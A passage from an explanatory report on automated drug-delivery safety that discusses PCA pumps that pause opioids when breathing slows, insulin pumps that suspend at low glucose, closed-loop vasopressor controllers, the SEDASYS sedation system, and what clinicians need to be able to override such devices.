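A warning protects a patient only if someone notices it and acts in time. The argument for letting a pump stop by itself has three premises: a sensor can detect the danger, the danger develops faster than staff respond, and a needless pause does little harm. All three are plausible for opioids and insulin, though neither drug fits them perfectly.

### The argument applied to opioids

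In patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), the patient presses a button for a small opioid dose, and a lockout interval stops the pump from giving another too soon. PCA has a built-in safeguard, because a patient who is too drowsy to press the button gets no more drug. The safeguard fails if a relative presses the button, or if the pump also runs a continuous background infusion. Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, note that a background infusion may slow breathing further in patients who are new to opioids, without improving their pain relief.

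Two sensors can detect the danger. A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, measures how much oxygen the blood carries. A capnograph samples the patient's breath through a thin tube at the nose and measures its carbon dioxide, which also gives the breathing rate. The oximeter can miss the problem in patients receiving extra oxygen, because their oxygen level may stay normal while their breathing fails. *Clinical Experience with Capnography Monitoring for PCA Patients* (Maddox and Williams, 2012) describes two hospitals in Savannah, Georgia, where the carbon dioxide alarm sounded as much as two hours before the oxygen alarm.

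Telling dangerous slow breathing from the harmless kind is harder than measuring the breathing rate. Overdyk and colleagues monitored 178 PCA patients continuously, and 41% of them breathed fewer than 10 times a minute for at least three minutes. McCarter and colleagues counted only rates below 6 breaths a minute and found them in 1.4% of PCA patients, according to *Nocturnal respiratory abnormalities among ward-level postoperative patients*. Even an accurate sensor can be a poor guide to which patients are in danger, depending on where the hospital sets the limit.

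The second premise is true if staff rely on routine checks. Maddox and Williams describe nurses recording the breathing rate every 30 minutes at first and later only every two to four hours. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* points out that the check can also hide slow breathing, because the nurse rouses the patient, who then breathes faster for a while. But a pump that can pause already has a monitor that can sound an alarm, so the pause adds protection only between the alarm and someone's arrival. That may be seconds in intensive care and much longer on a busy ward at night.

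The third premise is strong for opioids, because pain returns gradually after a mistaken pause. Lee and colleagues examined 92 malpractice claims in which opioids had possibly, probably or definitely slowed a patient's breathing, and 77% of the claims involved death or severe brain damage. Malpractice claims over-represent the worst outcomes, but these show how much worse a missed overdose can be than an hour of pain.

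### How the Alaris PCA pause works

BD's Alaris pump has modules that clip onto a shared control unit. If a hospital attaches a PCA module and a monitoring module to the same unit, the monitor can pause the opioid. According to BD's *Pain Management Portfolio FAQs* (2016), a low breathing rate measured by the capnography module or low oxygen saturation measured by the oximeter can trigger the pause. The carbon dioxide level does not trigger it, although the Savannah hospitals found that level to be the earliest indicator of trouble.

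The hospital must enable the feature separately for each PCA drug, and the monitoring module must be attached and running. When a nurse programs a covered drug, the pump prompts the nurse to attach a monitor and review the pause limits. BD's *Alaris System User Manual* indicates that the nurse can confirm these messages and continue, but the pause does not activate if no monitor is running. Hospitals can prevent this with a setting that requires a monitor to be attached.

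Three settings then control what happens as breathing slows. The values below come from an example in BD's *PCA Pause Protocol and Alaris™ EtCO₂ Module alarm settings* (2020).

| Setting | Breaths per minute | Effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm limit | 7 | The monitor alarms and the infusion continues | Bedside staff |
| Pause limit | 5 | The pump alarms and pauses | Bedside staff, but not below the floor |
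| Floor | 4 | Sets the lowest pause limit that staff can choose | The hospital, not bedside staff |

The pause limit must be below the alarm limit, so staff should get a warning before the drug stops. The alarm's noise may also rouse a sleeping patient enough to breathe. If breathing keeps slowing and stays below the pause limit, the PCA module alarms, the infusion pauses and the patient's button stops working. The pump displays "PCA PAUSED – LOCKOUT", according to LSUHSC's nursing school training course *Alaris® PCA module*. The monitor keeps alarming while the readings remain outside its limits.

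According to BD, the Alaris module stays paused until a clinician has dealt with the alarm at the pump and the patient's readings have returned to within the hospital's limits. In most designs a clinician can restart a paused infusion immediately, but the Alaris restart key does not work while the readings stay low, even if the clinician disagrees with the pause.

A nurse may be able to override the pause. The user manual describes how to disable it for either sensor at the bedside while leaving the monitoring on, with pressing "START" as the last step, but does not specify whether this works once a pause has begun. If it does, a nurse can override the pause within seconds. Otherwise, the nurse has to wait for better readings or give the drug another way. A hospital should test this on its own pumps before an emergency.

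Waiting is reasonable if the low reading is accurate, because a patient breathing five times a minute should not get more opioid. If the tube has slipped from the nose, refitting it should bring the readings back. The rule works least well when the reading is accurate but the clinician still wants to continue, as with a dying patient whose breathing is naturally slowing and whose doctors are aiming for comfort.

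### Results from hospitals that introduced the pause

The largest evaluation comes from Wesley Medical Center in Kansas. *Impact of Adoption of Smart Pump System With Continuous Capnography Monitoring* (2020) compared patients who received opioids there before the hospital changed its practice with patients who received them afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given opioids | 139,734 | 267,573 |
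| Severe adverse reactions per 10,000 patients | 3.08 | 0.64 |
| Average days of opioid treatment | 2.05 | 1.37 |

The rates correspond to about 43 severe reactions before the change and 17 after it, a fall of 79% per patient. The difference is statistically significant, but it can't be credited to the pause, because the hospital introduced the pause together with staff education, new PCA policies and continuous capnography. Before 2010, the hospital had monitored at-risk patients mainly with pulse oximeters, according to Patient Safety Solutions, so many of them gained a much better alarm at the same time as the pause.

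Patients spent a third less time on opioids, which may also explain some of the improvement. Dividing the rates by the average length of treatment gives about 1.5 severe reactions per 10,000 patient-days before and 0.47 after, a fall of 69%, so most of the difference remains. Other changes in care over those years could also have contributed. The comparison also covers everyone who received opioids, including patients who took tablets and could not have been protected by a pump.

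The Savannah hospitals had similar results on a smaller scale. Three PCA patients were seriously harmed in the two years before the hospitals introduced capnography in 2004. Over the following years, more than 5,000 patients received opioids by PCA or epidural, and none had to be intubated, went to intensive care, died or suffered brain damage because of slowed breathing. But hospitals often buy equipment after an unusually bad run, so the next few years would probably have looked better anyway. Respiratory therapists also assessed every PCA patient at least once every 12 hours. Maddox had received speaking fees from CareFusion, which then made the Alaris pump, and from Oridion, which made the capnography equipment.

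In the three rescues that Maddox and Williams describe in detail, the alarm and the staff helped more than the pause did. In one, a respiratory therapist down the hall heard the alarm and found a patient breathing four times a minute. The patient had not yet received any drug from the PCA pump, and medication from surgery and the recovery room had caused the slow breathing. The therapist woke the patient and encouraged deep breaths. In another, a nurse found a patient on hydromorphone breathing nine times a minute, and a doctor stopped the continuous part of the infusion. A pump with a pause limit of 5 breaths a minute would have kept running at that rate.

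To isolate the effect of the pause, a trial would have to give every patient the same monitor and alarm and switch on the pause for only half of them. Severe reactions are so rare that the trial would need about 157,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 per 10,000. Smaller trials can't show whether the pause prevents these reactions. Califano and colleagues report that meta-analyses of PCA outside intensive care could not even assess slowed breathing, because most of the included studies recorded no cases. A more realistic trial might measure how long patients' breathing stays dangerously slow, though this would be weaker evidence about deaths and brain damage.

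### A pump that also spaces out the doses

A pump tested in Singapore goes further than the Alaris feature because it can restart by itself and then lengthen the patient's wait between doses. In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)*, Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020) gave it to 19 women after gynaecological surgery. Each press of the button delivered 1 mg of morphine, with an initial lockout of 7 minutes.

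The pump averages oxygen saturation and heart rate over 15-second periods. If a reading crosses the safety threshold, the pump pauses and checks again after a set time. If the reading has recovered, dosing resumes with a longer lockout; otherwise, the pump sounds an alarm. A critically abnormal reading triggers an emergency stop, and a nurse or doctor must review the patient and restart the pump by hand. While the readings are normal, the software can shorten or lengthen the lockout according to how often the patient asks for pain relief.

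A lockout of 7 minutes allows at most eight or nine doses an hour, and doubling it to 14 minutes would allow four or five. The women used an average of 12.5 mg in the first 24 hours, or about half a milligram an hour, so a longer lockout would seldom have restricted them over a whole day. It could still restrict a patient during a painful hour, such as when she first gets out of bed.

Fourteen of the 19 women had at least one safety pause, with a median of five, and ten had an emergency stop. Sng and colleagues report no clinically significant respiratory events, but because the study had no comparison group, it can't show whether the pauses prevented trouble or were mostly unnecessary. Every patient's oxygen saturation fell below 95%, but it stayed there for more than five minutes in only six, so many of the dips corrected themselves quickly.

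Sng and colleagues suggest that the pump may explain why the women spent a median of only 1.9% of the time below 95%, compared with 65% and 40% on the first two nights after surgery in an older study. Different patients and operations could easily account for that gap. The women were also at low risk because the researchers excluded patients with sleep apnoea or a history of significant lung disease, who would need such a pump most. All 19 women said they were satisfied with it. Their median pain score on moving was 5 out of 10 at 12 hours and 3 at 24 hours. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the pauses made their pain worse.

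The system had no sensor for breathing rate, and Sng and colleagues planned to add one. They also wanted better sensors and a larger trial with higher-risk patients, because artefacts in the readings could cause false alerts.

### Linking a separate monitor to a pump

The Alaris monitor and pump come from one manufacturer and share a control unit. Many hospitals have monitors and pumps from different companies, so researchers have designed interlocks, in which a supervising program reads the monitor and controls the pump over a network.

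Arney, Pajic and colleagues (2010), in *Toward patient safety in closed-loop medical device systems*, modelled an interlock between a pulse oximeter and a PCA pump. They found that a simple controller could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures. For example, if the controller sends a "stop" command and the network fails just before it arrives, the pump keeps infusing. Their more complex controller instead tells the pump how long it can safely run, and the pump stops when that time is up unless the controller extends it.

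This default suits an opioid. With a vasopressor, the pump would instead have to keep the last reliable rate running when the connection fails.

Existing pumps respond differently to missing readings. The Singapore pump pauses if it receives no readings for a 15-second period, so a loose sensor stops the drug. The Alaris pause works only when a monitor is running, so a patient with no monitor attached still gets the opioid. The first approach causes more needless pauses, and the second can leave a patient unprotected without anyone noticing.

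Delays are another hazard because they add up. Suppose the oximeter averages its readings over 15 seconds, the program waits 30 seconds to rule out a stray value, and the network and pump take another 5. The pump then stops 50 seconds after the patient's oxygen level crosses the limit, and that level may have fallen some minutes after breathing began to slow. The interlock has to act early enough to allow for these delays and for the drug already in the patient's body. Staff also have to link the right devices. If they link a pump to the monitor at the next bed, one patient's slow breathing stops the other patient's pain relief while the dangerous infusion continues.

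### Insulin pumps that suspend delivery at low glucose

The three premises apply differently to insulin. A sensor under the skin can detect falling glucose, but its reading lags several minutes behind blood glucose, and lying on the sensor can produce a false low. Glucose usually falls more slowly than breathing can fail, so a nurse who is awake and nearby may have time to respond. A person asleep at home may not hear the alarm, and low glucose can cause confusion or unconsciousness. A short unnecessary pause does little harm, but a long one can be dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes.

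The ASPIRE In-Home trial tested a pump designed around these facts. Bergenstal and colleagues published the trial in 2013 as *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. When the sensor reading reached a preset low value, the pump sounded an alarm and stopped insulin. The wearer could restart delivery at any time. If nobody responded, the pump resumed delivery by itself after two hours.

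The trial randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and a history of low glucose at night to two groups. For three months, both groups wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but only one group had the automatic suspension. The opioid studies lack this comparison between monitoring with and without automatic suspension.

People with the suspension feature had 1.5 episodes of low glucose at night per week, compared with 2.2 in the comparison group. A measure that combines how low glucose fell and how long it stayed low was 38% smaller with the feature. Four people in the comparison group had a severe episode and nobody with the feature did, though these cases are too few to be strong evidence.

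The feature did not appear to cause harmful high glucose. Average glucose over the three months, measured by a blood test called HbA1c, changed by a similar amount in both groups, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. The pump stayed off for the full two hours 1,438 times at night, and the average sensor reading afterwards was about 93 mg/dL, within the normal range. If many of the suspensions had been false alarms, glucose would probably have risen much further. Some people may still have ended well above that average.

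Later pumps act before glucose is low. In the PROLOG trial, Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) tested a pump that suspends insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes and restarts it once glucose begins to rise. Each of 103 people used the pump for three weeks with this feature and three weeks without it. They spent a median of 2.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the feature and 3.2% without it, a small difference of about nine minutes a day. The feature did not increase time above 180 mg/dL. Newer systems can also raise the insulin dose automatically.

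If nobody responds to a pause, the Alaris PCA pump stays off because more opioid could still harm a patient whose breathing has not recovered. The insulin pumps restart because the danger from having no insulin grows with time. A time limit on the pause is therefore an essential safeguard for insulin but would be a mistake for an opioid.

In these trials, people wore their own pumps at home, mostly without a nurse nearby. In intensive care, staff can give intravenous glucose within minutes, and illness and other drugs can make glucose much less predictable. The trials are good evidence that an automatic pause can reduce low glucose, but they don't show how much it would help a hospital patient on an intravenous insulin infusion.

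### False pauses, untreated pain and switching the feature off

Hospitals can reduce false pauses by lowering the breathing-rate limit, but the pump then responds later to a real emergency. The Savannah hospitals first set their alarm to sound at 10 breaths a minute or after 30 seconds without a breath, and staff got more nuisance alarms than expected. They lowered the breathing limit to 6 and raised the carbon dioxide limit from 50 to 60 mmHg. The Alaris pause limit must be below the alarm limit, so with the alarm set at 6, the pump pauses at 5 or lower. A patient breathing that slowly may already need help.

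Figures from Overdyk, McCarter and Wesley Medical Center allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Among 10,000 patients, about 4,100 would breathe fewer than 10 times a minute at some point, about 140 would breathe fewer than 6 times, and about 3 would have a severe reaction. Even if all 3 crossed the limit, they would make up less than 0.1% of the patients who fell below 10 and about 2% of those who fell below 6. With the invented harms used earlier, pausing an opioid was worthwhile above about 2%, so a limit of 6 would be borderline and a limit of 10 far too sensitive. This estimate probably understates the value of pausing, because staff rescue some patients before they have a severe reaction. It also combines figures from different groups of patients. Even so, it suggests that a limit of 10 may be useful for an alarm but poor for a pause.

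Some false pauses are caused by the sensor rather than the limit. Maddox and Williams list several problems with capnography outside intensive care, including displaced devices, restricted movement and patients who don't keep the tube on. They found that patients accepted the tube more readily when staff explained its purpose before surgery. BD warns that surroundings and the patient's condition can affect the readings. It advises staff who doubt a measurement to assess the patient by other means before checking the module.

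A brief false pause withholds perhaps one or two doses, but a long one can leave a patient in considerable pain, especially at night. If a PCA pump stays off from midnight until six, the morphine in the patient's blood falls to about an eighth of its midnight level, assuming a half-life of two hours. The patient may press the button repeatedly without knowing why it no longer works. Severe pain after surgery can also keep patients from coughing or breathing deeply, which makes lung complications more likely.

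Staff who get too many false pauses can lower the pause limit as far as the hospital's minimum or disable the feature. Disabling the Alaris pause removes only the automatic stop. The monitor still alarms and the drug library's dose limits still apply, so this is less drastic than running the pump in basic mode. But someone has to remember to turn the pause back on, and the next nurse may assume that the pump will pause if breathing slows.

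Disabling the automatic pause is sometimes right, as when a dying patient's slow breathing is expected. A hospital can learn whether its limits are sensible by recording why staff disable the feature and what they find when they reach a paused pump. If they mostly find displaced tubes, the hospital needs better-fitting sensors, and lowering the limit would only delay the pause for patients whose breathing is failing.

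## Systems that change the dose without asking

If software can only pause an infusion, its only alternative to the clinician's dose is no drug at all. Pausing is often enough for an opioid, but a patient on norepinephrine may need a slightly higher or lower dose every few minutes. A closed-loop controller can make those changes by itself.

### Why a controller can overshoot

The controller in the first section had a target of 65 mmHg and a reading of 58. Suppose it now adds 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute of norepinephrine for each mmHg of shortfall, five times as much as before. The dose then rises by 0.07, from 0.10 to 0.17.

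Suppose also that each extra 0.01 raises this patient's pressure by 1 mmHg, so 0.07 is exactly the dose needed, but that a change of dose takes two minutes to act. The controller takes a reading every minute and applies the same rule each time.

| Minute | Pressure (mmHg) | Change of dose | New dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | +0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 58 | +0.07 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 65 | none | 0.24 |
| 3 | 72 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
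| 4 | 72 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 65 | none | 0.10 |
| 6 | 58 | +0.07 | 0.17 |

At minute 1 the first dose increase has not yet taken effect, so the controller repeats it. By minute 3 the pressure is 7 mmHg too high. The controller then cuts the dose too far, and the cycle repeats every six minutes. With the weaker reaction of 0.002 per mmHg, the pressure would climb to about 64 mmHg in eight minutes without overshooting, but the patient would spend longer with low pressure.

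Many controllers therefore use more than the current error. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller also accounts for how long the error has lasted and how quickly it is changing, so it can lower the dose while the pressure is already rising fast.

### Limits on the controller

Even a well-tuned rule can produce a dangerous dose from a bad reading. When a nurse takes blood from the line that measures the pressure, the reading may briefly fall to 5. The rule above would then add 0.60 to the dose in one minute. If the controller were limited to changing the dose by 0.02 a minute, the same false reading would do little harm before the true one returned.

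FDA recommends that makers of closed-loop devices consider limits on how fast the dose changes, on the highest and lowest dose, and on the total dose over time. The lower limit matters for a vasopressor because a falsely high blood pressure reading could otherwise lead the controller to stop the drug. A limit on the total matters more for drugs that build up in the body, such as propofol, because the total can be too large even when each rate is acceptable.

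The total should include drug that the patient has received but has not yet taken effect. In the example, a controller that counted the first 0.07 as yet to take effect would add nothing at minute 1, and the pressure would reach 65 at minute 2 and stay there. Wearable insulin pumps rely heavily on this kind of calculation because insulin under the skin keeps acting for hours. The calculation depends on an estimate of how strongly the patient responds, so if this patient responded twice as strongly as expected, the pressure would still overshoot to 72.

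A limit can also leave the patient undertreated. If the pressure is still 55 at the maximum dose, the controller cannot give more. FDA recommends that the device alert the user when the dose has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without the patient reaching the target.

### Trials of closed-loop vasopressors

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with 215 patients. All six compared a closed-loop system with clinicians who adjusted the vasopressor by hand.

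Five of the trials, with 176 patients, measured blood pressure control. The closed-loop systems increased the time patients spent in the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and reduced the time with low pressure by 18 percentage points (8 to 29). Over two hours, that would be about 41 more minutes in range and 22 fewer with low pressure. The size of the benefit varied widely between trials, partly because they used different controllers, targets and definitions of low pressure. For example, one trial aimed for 65 to 75 mmHg and another aimed for 80 to 90 mmHg.

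All of these outcomes measure time in range. The evidence on harm is much weaker. Three trials reported major adverse events, and the pooled result is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to more than a tripling. No trial found a significant difference in how long patients stayed in intensive care.

The trials were also too small to find rare failures, because only 106 patients had the closed-loop systems. Even if a controller seriously harmed one patient in 100, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing no such case among 106.

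Most of the patients were having or recovering from surgery, and observation in intensive care usually lasted two to four hours. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues write that the pooled pressure results come only from surgical patients, but their table includes an intensive care trial of 18 people with severe brain injury. Only one trial, with 39 patients, involved septic shock. Its controller withdrew norepinephrine as patients recovered, and the trial did not report time in range. In the first 28 days, the closed-loop group spent a median of 3 days alive and out of intensive care, compared with 7 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

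A second pooled analysis, by Chiou and colleagues, covers eight trials and 640 patients, many of them women having caesareans. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues report that it also found better pressure control but no significant reduction in the amount of drug used.

Better control does not always improve patients' outcomes. The clearest evidence comes from a much larger trial of automated ventilators. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) followed 1,201 intensive care patients in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Closed-loop ventilation improved the quality of ventilation, but patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator, against 16.3 with conventional care, and just as many died. These results may not apply to drugs, and automated vasopressor control might still prevent kidney or heart damage,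 but showing that will require trials far larger than the existing ones.

Closed-loop insulin trials also focus on time in range, usually the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Severe low glucose and ketoacidosis are rare enough that a trial can easily miss a difference in their rates. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review, lists more precise dosing, lower drug use and faster recovery among the possible advantages of closed-loop control of anaesthesia. But the controller is guided by a brain signal, and the FDA warns that muscle relaxants, vasopressors, movement and electrical surgical tools can all affect the measured depth of anaesthesia.

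### Conventional and learned controllers

None of the six vasopressor trials tested a controller that had learned its dosing rule from data. The controllers used PID control, fixed predictive rules, or fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with degrees such as "slightly low". Engineers can examine such rules before use and work out how the controller will respond to a given reading.

Machine learning can also be limited to estimating the patient's condition. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy* describes a system for treating shock that researchers tested in eight anaesthetised dogs. A machine-learning program used the shape of the blood pressure wave to estimate how much blood the heart was pumping, and a model of the circulation then set the doses of norepinephrine and fluid. The dosing rule was conventional,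 but a wrong estimate could still lead to a wrong dose.

The learned sepsis models described earlier, including the AI Clinician, made recommendations about past patients or for doctors in experiments. The model did not control a patient's pump in any of those studies, so they provide no bedside evidence for a learned controller. The good results of PID controllers can't substitute for that evidence, because they don't show how a learned rule behaves with a patient unlike those in its training data.

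Timing is also a problem, because the AI Clinician learned from data in four-hour blocks, while norepinephrine acts within minutes. A policy that chooses a reasonable average dose for the next four hours may be useless or dangerous for choosing the dose for the next minute. FDA raises the same issue with simpler rules. If a study adjusted an infusion once an hour according to a table, and a controller applies the table more often, FDA recommends that the maker examine how the faster updates could affect the patient.

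The FDA asks device makers who use machine learning to describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the patients in the data represent the patients the device is meant for. This would help reviewers notice a mismatch, such as a controller for septic shock trained mostly on data from surgical patients.

### When clinician and controller work against each other

When a clinician disagrees with a closed-loop system, the clinician often acts and the controller responds to the effect on the patient, without any message appearing on the screen.

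Changing the target works best when the dispute is about the goal. But a clinician could misuse this setting by entering 75 mmHg to get more drug into a patient whose pressure should be 65. The controller would then keep adjusting the dose to reach 75, even though no one wants the patient's pressure that high.

Manual control lets the clinician set the dose directly. It is the right choice when the sensor is wrong or something has happened that the controller can't take into account. The controller then stops making its frequent adjustments, and a nurse has to take over.

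The most dangerous case is when a clinician gives an extra dose while automatic control is still on. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is steady at 65 mmHg on 0.15 micrograms per kg per minute of norepinephrine. A doctor is about to give a sedative that will lower the pressure, so she first injects extra vasopressor from a syringe. The pressure rises to 80. Under the rule above, the controller cuts the infusion by 0.15, to zero. Some minutes later the injection wears off, the sedative takes effect, and the patient has no vasopressor running.

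If the doctor had raised the target to 80 first, the controller would not have withdrawn the drug. Limiting the change to 0.02 per minute would also have helped, since the infusion would still have been running at 0.05 after five minutes. Another solution is an extra-dose button that also holds the background rate until the dose has worn off.

Controllers should sometimes be allowed to counteract what clinicians do. If a doctor gives fluid and the pressure rises, the patient probably needs less norepinephrine, and a nurse would lower the dose too. The injection produced the same pressure reading but provided only brief support, whereas the fluid treated part of the problem.

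Two controllers on one patient can also affect each other. The FDA gives the example of one loop that controls blood pressure with a vasopressor and another that controls the depth of anaesthesia. If the second gives more propofol, blood pressure falls and the first gives more vasopressor. Both can reach their targets while the patient receives too much of both drugs.

### How a controller can hide deterioration

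A patient is bleeding slowly after an operation. At 14:00 the mean arterial pressure is 65 mmHg on 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute of norepinephrine. The system raises the dose to 0.15 by 14:30 and to 0.40 by 15:00 to maintain that pressure. The pressure is still 65, so an alarm set at 60 has not sounded. By the time the dose reaches its limit at 15:10 and the pressure begins to fall, the patient has lost a great deal of blood.

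With manual control, the low pressure would have set off the alarm, or a nurse would have had to raise the dose repeatedly. Either would probably have prompted someone to ask why. The FDA describes this hazard and recommends that the device display the current and past dose, with alarms where necessary. In this example, an alarm that sounds when the dose doubles within half an hour would have gone off before 14:30, while the pressure was still normal.

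Such an alarm can sound needlessly, because a dose can double for ordinary reasons. An increase from 0.02 to 0.04 is small, and sedatives often lower blood pressure, which can raise the dose of norepinephrine a patient needs. A better alarm might require both a large relative rise and a dose above some minimum, and it should display the reason. Unlike "high dose", a message such as "Pressure steady, norepinephrine tripled since 14:00" directs attention to the patient.

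The system tested in dogs shows how automation could remove another warning. It started vasopressin by itself once norepinephrine exceeded 1 microgram per kg per minute. In an intensive care unit, the team takes the need for a second vasopressor as a sign that the patient is getting worse. If software adds the drug without approval, it should at least call someone to the bedside.

### SEDASYS

SEDASYS, a machine from the Johnson & Johnson company Ethicon Endo-Surgery, gave propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and the machine was meant to let a doctor and nurse without training in general anaesthesia give the drug.

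FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how the machine worked. The clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. The starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kg per minute, and the clinician had to wait three minutes between increases. The machine regularly used sound and vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset, and it restricted increases according to the response.

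| What the monitors detected | What the machine did with the propofol | How the infusion resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation falling to 92%, or breathing becoming slow | Suspended it | By itself, at a lower rate, once the problem had cleared |
| Low oxygen or no breathing | Stopped it | The clinician restarted it after the alarm had cleared |
| Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate | Sounded an alarm and changed nothing | Not applicable |

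The makers chose the last row deliberately, because low blood pressure during an endoscopy may come from a fainting reflex, in which case less propofol may not be the right treatment. They reserved automatic action for signs closely linked to over-sedation and left the others to the doctor. Clinicians could also give a small extra dose during any of these alarms, although the machine warned them if the patient's breathing or oxygen was the problem. For a 70 kg patient, the extra dose was 17.5 mg over about 14 seconds. On the Alaris pump, by comparison, the restart key stays inactive until the patient's readings recover.

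The main trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight US sites in 2007 to SEDASYS or to the usual sedation with midazolam and an opioid. Its main outcome combined how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. For example, 20 seconds at 85% would score about 100.

| Procedure | Average score with SEDASYS | Average score with usual sedation | Could chance explain the difference? |
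|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 | Unlikely (p = 0.004) |
| Upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 | Yes (p = 0.315) |

Two sites had much higher scores than the others in both groups, but the colonoscopy result held when those sites were excluded. The outcome is closer to patient harm than time in a blood pressure range is, though most brief dips in oxygen cause no injury.

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from automatic control. The two groups received different drugs, and propofol wears off faster than midazolam. SEDASYS also raised the oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute when saturation fell below 96%, and to 12 at 88% or lower, which directly improves the score. In the comparison group, a nurse gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction, so the trial did not compare the machine with an anaesthetist.

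An FDA panel supported approving Sedasys, Ethicon's computer-assisted system for propofol sedation, in 2009, provided the labelling required a three-person team, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. But FDA refused approval in 2010, after groups of anaesthesiologists raised safety concerns, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. It approved the machine in May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. Ethicon offered it only to facilities with an anaesthesia professional immediately available, according to Becker's ASC's *FDA approves Sedasys computer assisted system for GI propofol sedation*.

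Gizmodo reported that only four hospitals were using SEDASYS by mid-2015. Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would withdraw the system. Gapinski (2016) reports that Ethicon denied safety played any part, and points to poor sales forecasts and unfavourable payment rules. The system had been recalled in May 2015, in FDA's most serious class, but the dosing software was not at fault. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes the recall to disinfecting methods outside the instructions, which had damaged the plastic of the control unit.

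Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 with the machine, compared with $2,000 without it. Keeping an anaesthesia professional on hand would presumably have reduced the promised saving. The article partly attributes the machine's slow uptake to a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists.

*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* gives reasons related to the machine's design. The machine could lower the dose automatically but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and the FDA had approved it only for moderate sedation, which satisfied neither patients nor clinicians. The first two limits were also safeguards. A controller that can only reduce a sedative is less likely to cause an overdose, but it saves less work because a doctor with a restless patient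 has to raise the dose by hand.

### Should a controller act without approval?

Speed is the strongest reason to let a system change the dose without asking. In one of the vasopressor trials, in patients recovering from heart surgery, the controller changed the norepinephrine rate a median of 581 times in two hours, about once every 12 seconds. Nurses in the comparison group changed it 13 times. A clinician who had to approve every change the controller made could do nothing else. The nurses' patients also spent about 21% of the time with blood pressure above 75 mmHg and norepinephrine still running, compared with 3% in the closed-loop group, so manual control left many patients on more drug than they needed.

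The trials compared closed-loop control with manual adjustment. They didn't test a pump that recommends a new rate every five or ten minutes and waits for a nurse to accept it. Such a pump might achieve part of the benefit, at least when a nurse is free to respond, so the trials don't prove that every change has to be automatic.

That condition makes workload important. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion*, one of the six trials, notes that adjusting vasopressors takes considerable time and attention that staff could give to other duties. Patients benefit from the time saved only if staff use it for their care. If the hospital instead gives each nurse more patients, they lose that benefit and have fewer staff nearby when the controller fails.

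Critics can fairly object that no designer can model everything. If blood pressure falls because a surgeon is pressing on a large vein or the patient is having an allergic reaction, the controller will give more vasopressor, which may support the patient for a few minutes but does not treat the cause. One partial answer, based on SEDASYS, is for the system to act automatically only on signals with a fairly clear meaning and to call a clinician for the rest. A fall in blood pressure is rarely that clear, because it can have many causes. For a vasopressor, the better defence is that raising the dose is usually a sensible first step while a clinician looks for the cause, provided the controller calls one.

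Sensor errors are a harder problem. If a pressure sensor slips 10 cm below the heart, it reads about 7 mmHg too high. A controller that holds the displayed pressure at 65 mmHg then keeps the patient's actual pressure near 58, while every chart shows excellent control. A nurse who relies on the same display makes the same mistake, but may notice that the patient looks worse or that the sensor has moved. A second display of the same signal would repeat the error, but the device can detect it by comparing the sensor's reading with a separate measurement, such as one from an arm cuff.

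The objection about oversight is that people pay less attention to a system that usually works, and may lose the skill to do its job themselves. Trials that last two to four hours, with researchers present, are a poor test of this because people are watching the controller closely. They don't show what happens on a busy night shift in its third month of use.

A clinician can keep some oversight by approving a range of doses instead of every change. A doctor might, for example, allow norepinephrine between 0.05 and 0.25 micrograms per kg per minute for the next hour. The controller would adjust the dose freely within that range, and at either limit it would hold the rate and call for help. A false reading could then not stop the drug or raise the dose indefinitely, and the bleeding patient's rising dose would have brought someone to the bedside before 15:00. However, a patient who suddenly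 collapsed would stay at 0.25 until somebody came, although an ordinary pump would have left the same patient at 0.10.

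## What human override needs in order to work

A controller that holds the rate and alerts staff protects the patient only if somebody comes and knows what to do. Most of the systems described so far formally allow clinicians to override them by pressing a key, switching to manual control or leaving the drug library, but clinicians may not be able to do so in practice. For example, a nurse turning a patient in the next room is allowed to restart a paused norepinephrine infusion, but can't do it within the next minute.

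The practical ability requires all of the following:

- noticing that the system has acted wrongly, or is about to
- understanding what it did and why
- enough time before harm begins
- the skill to take over the treatment
- access to the control
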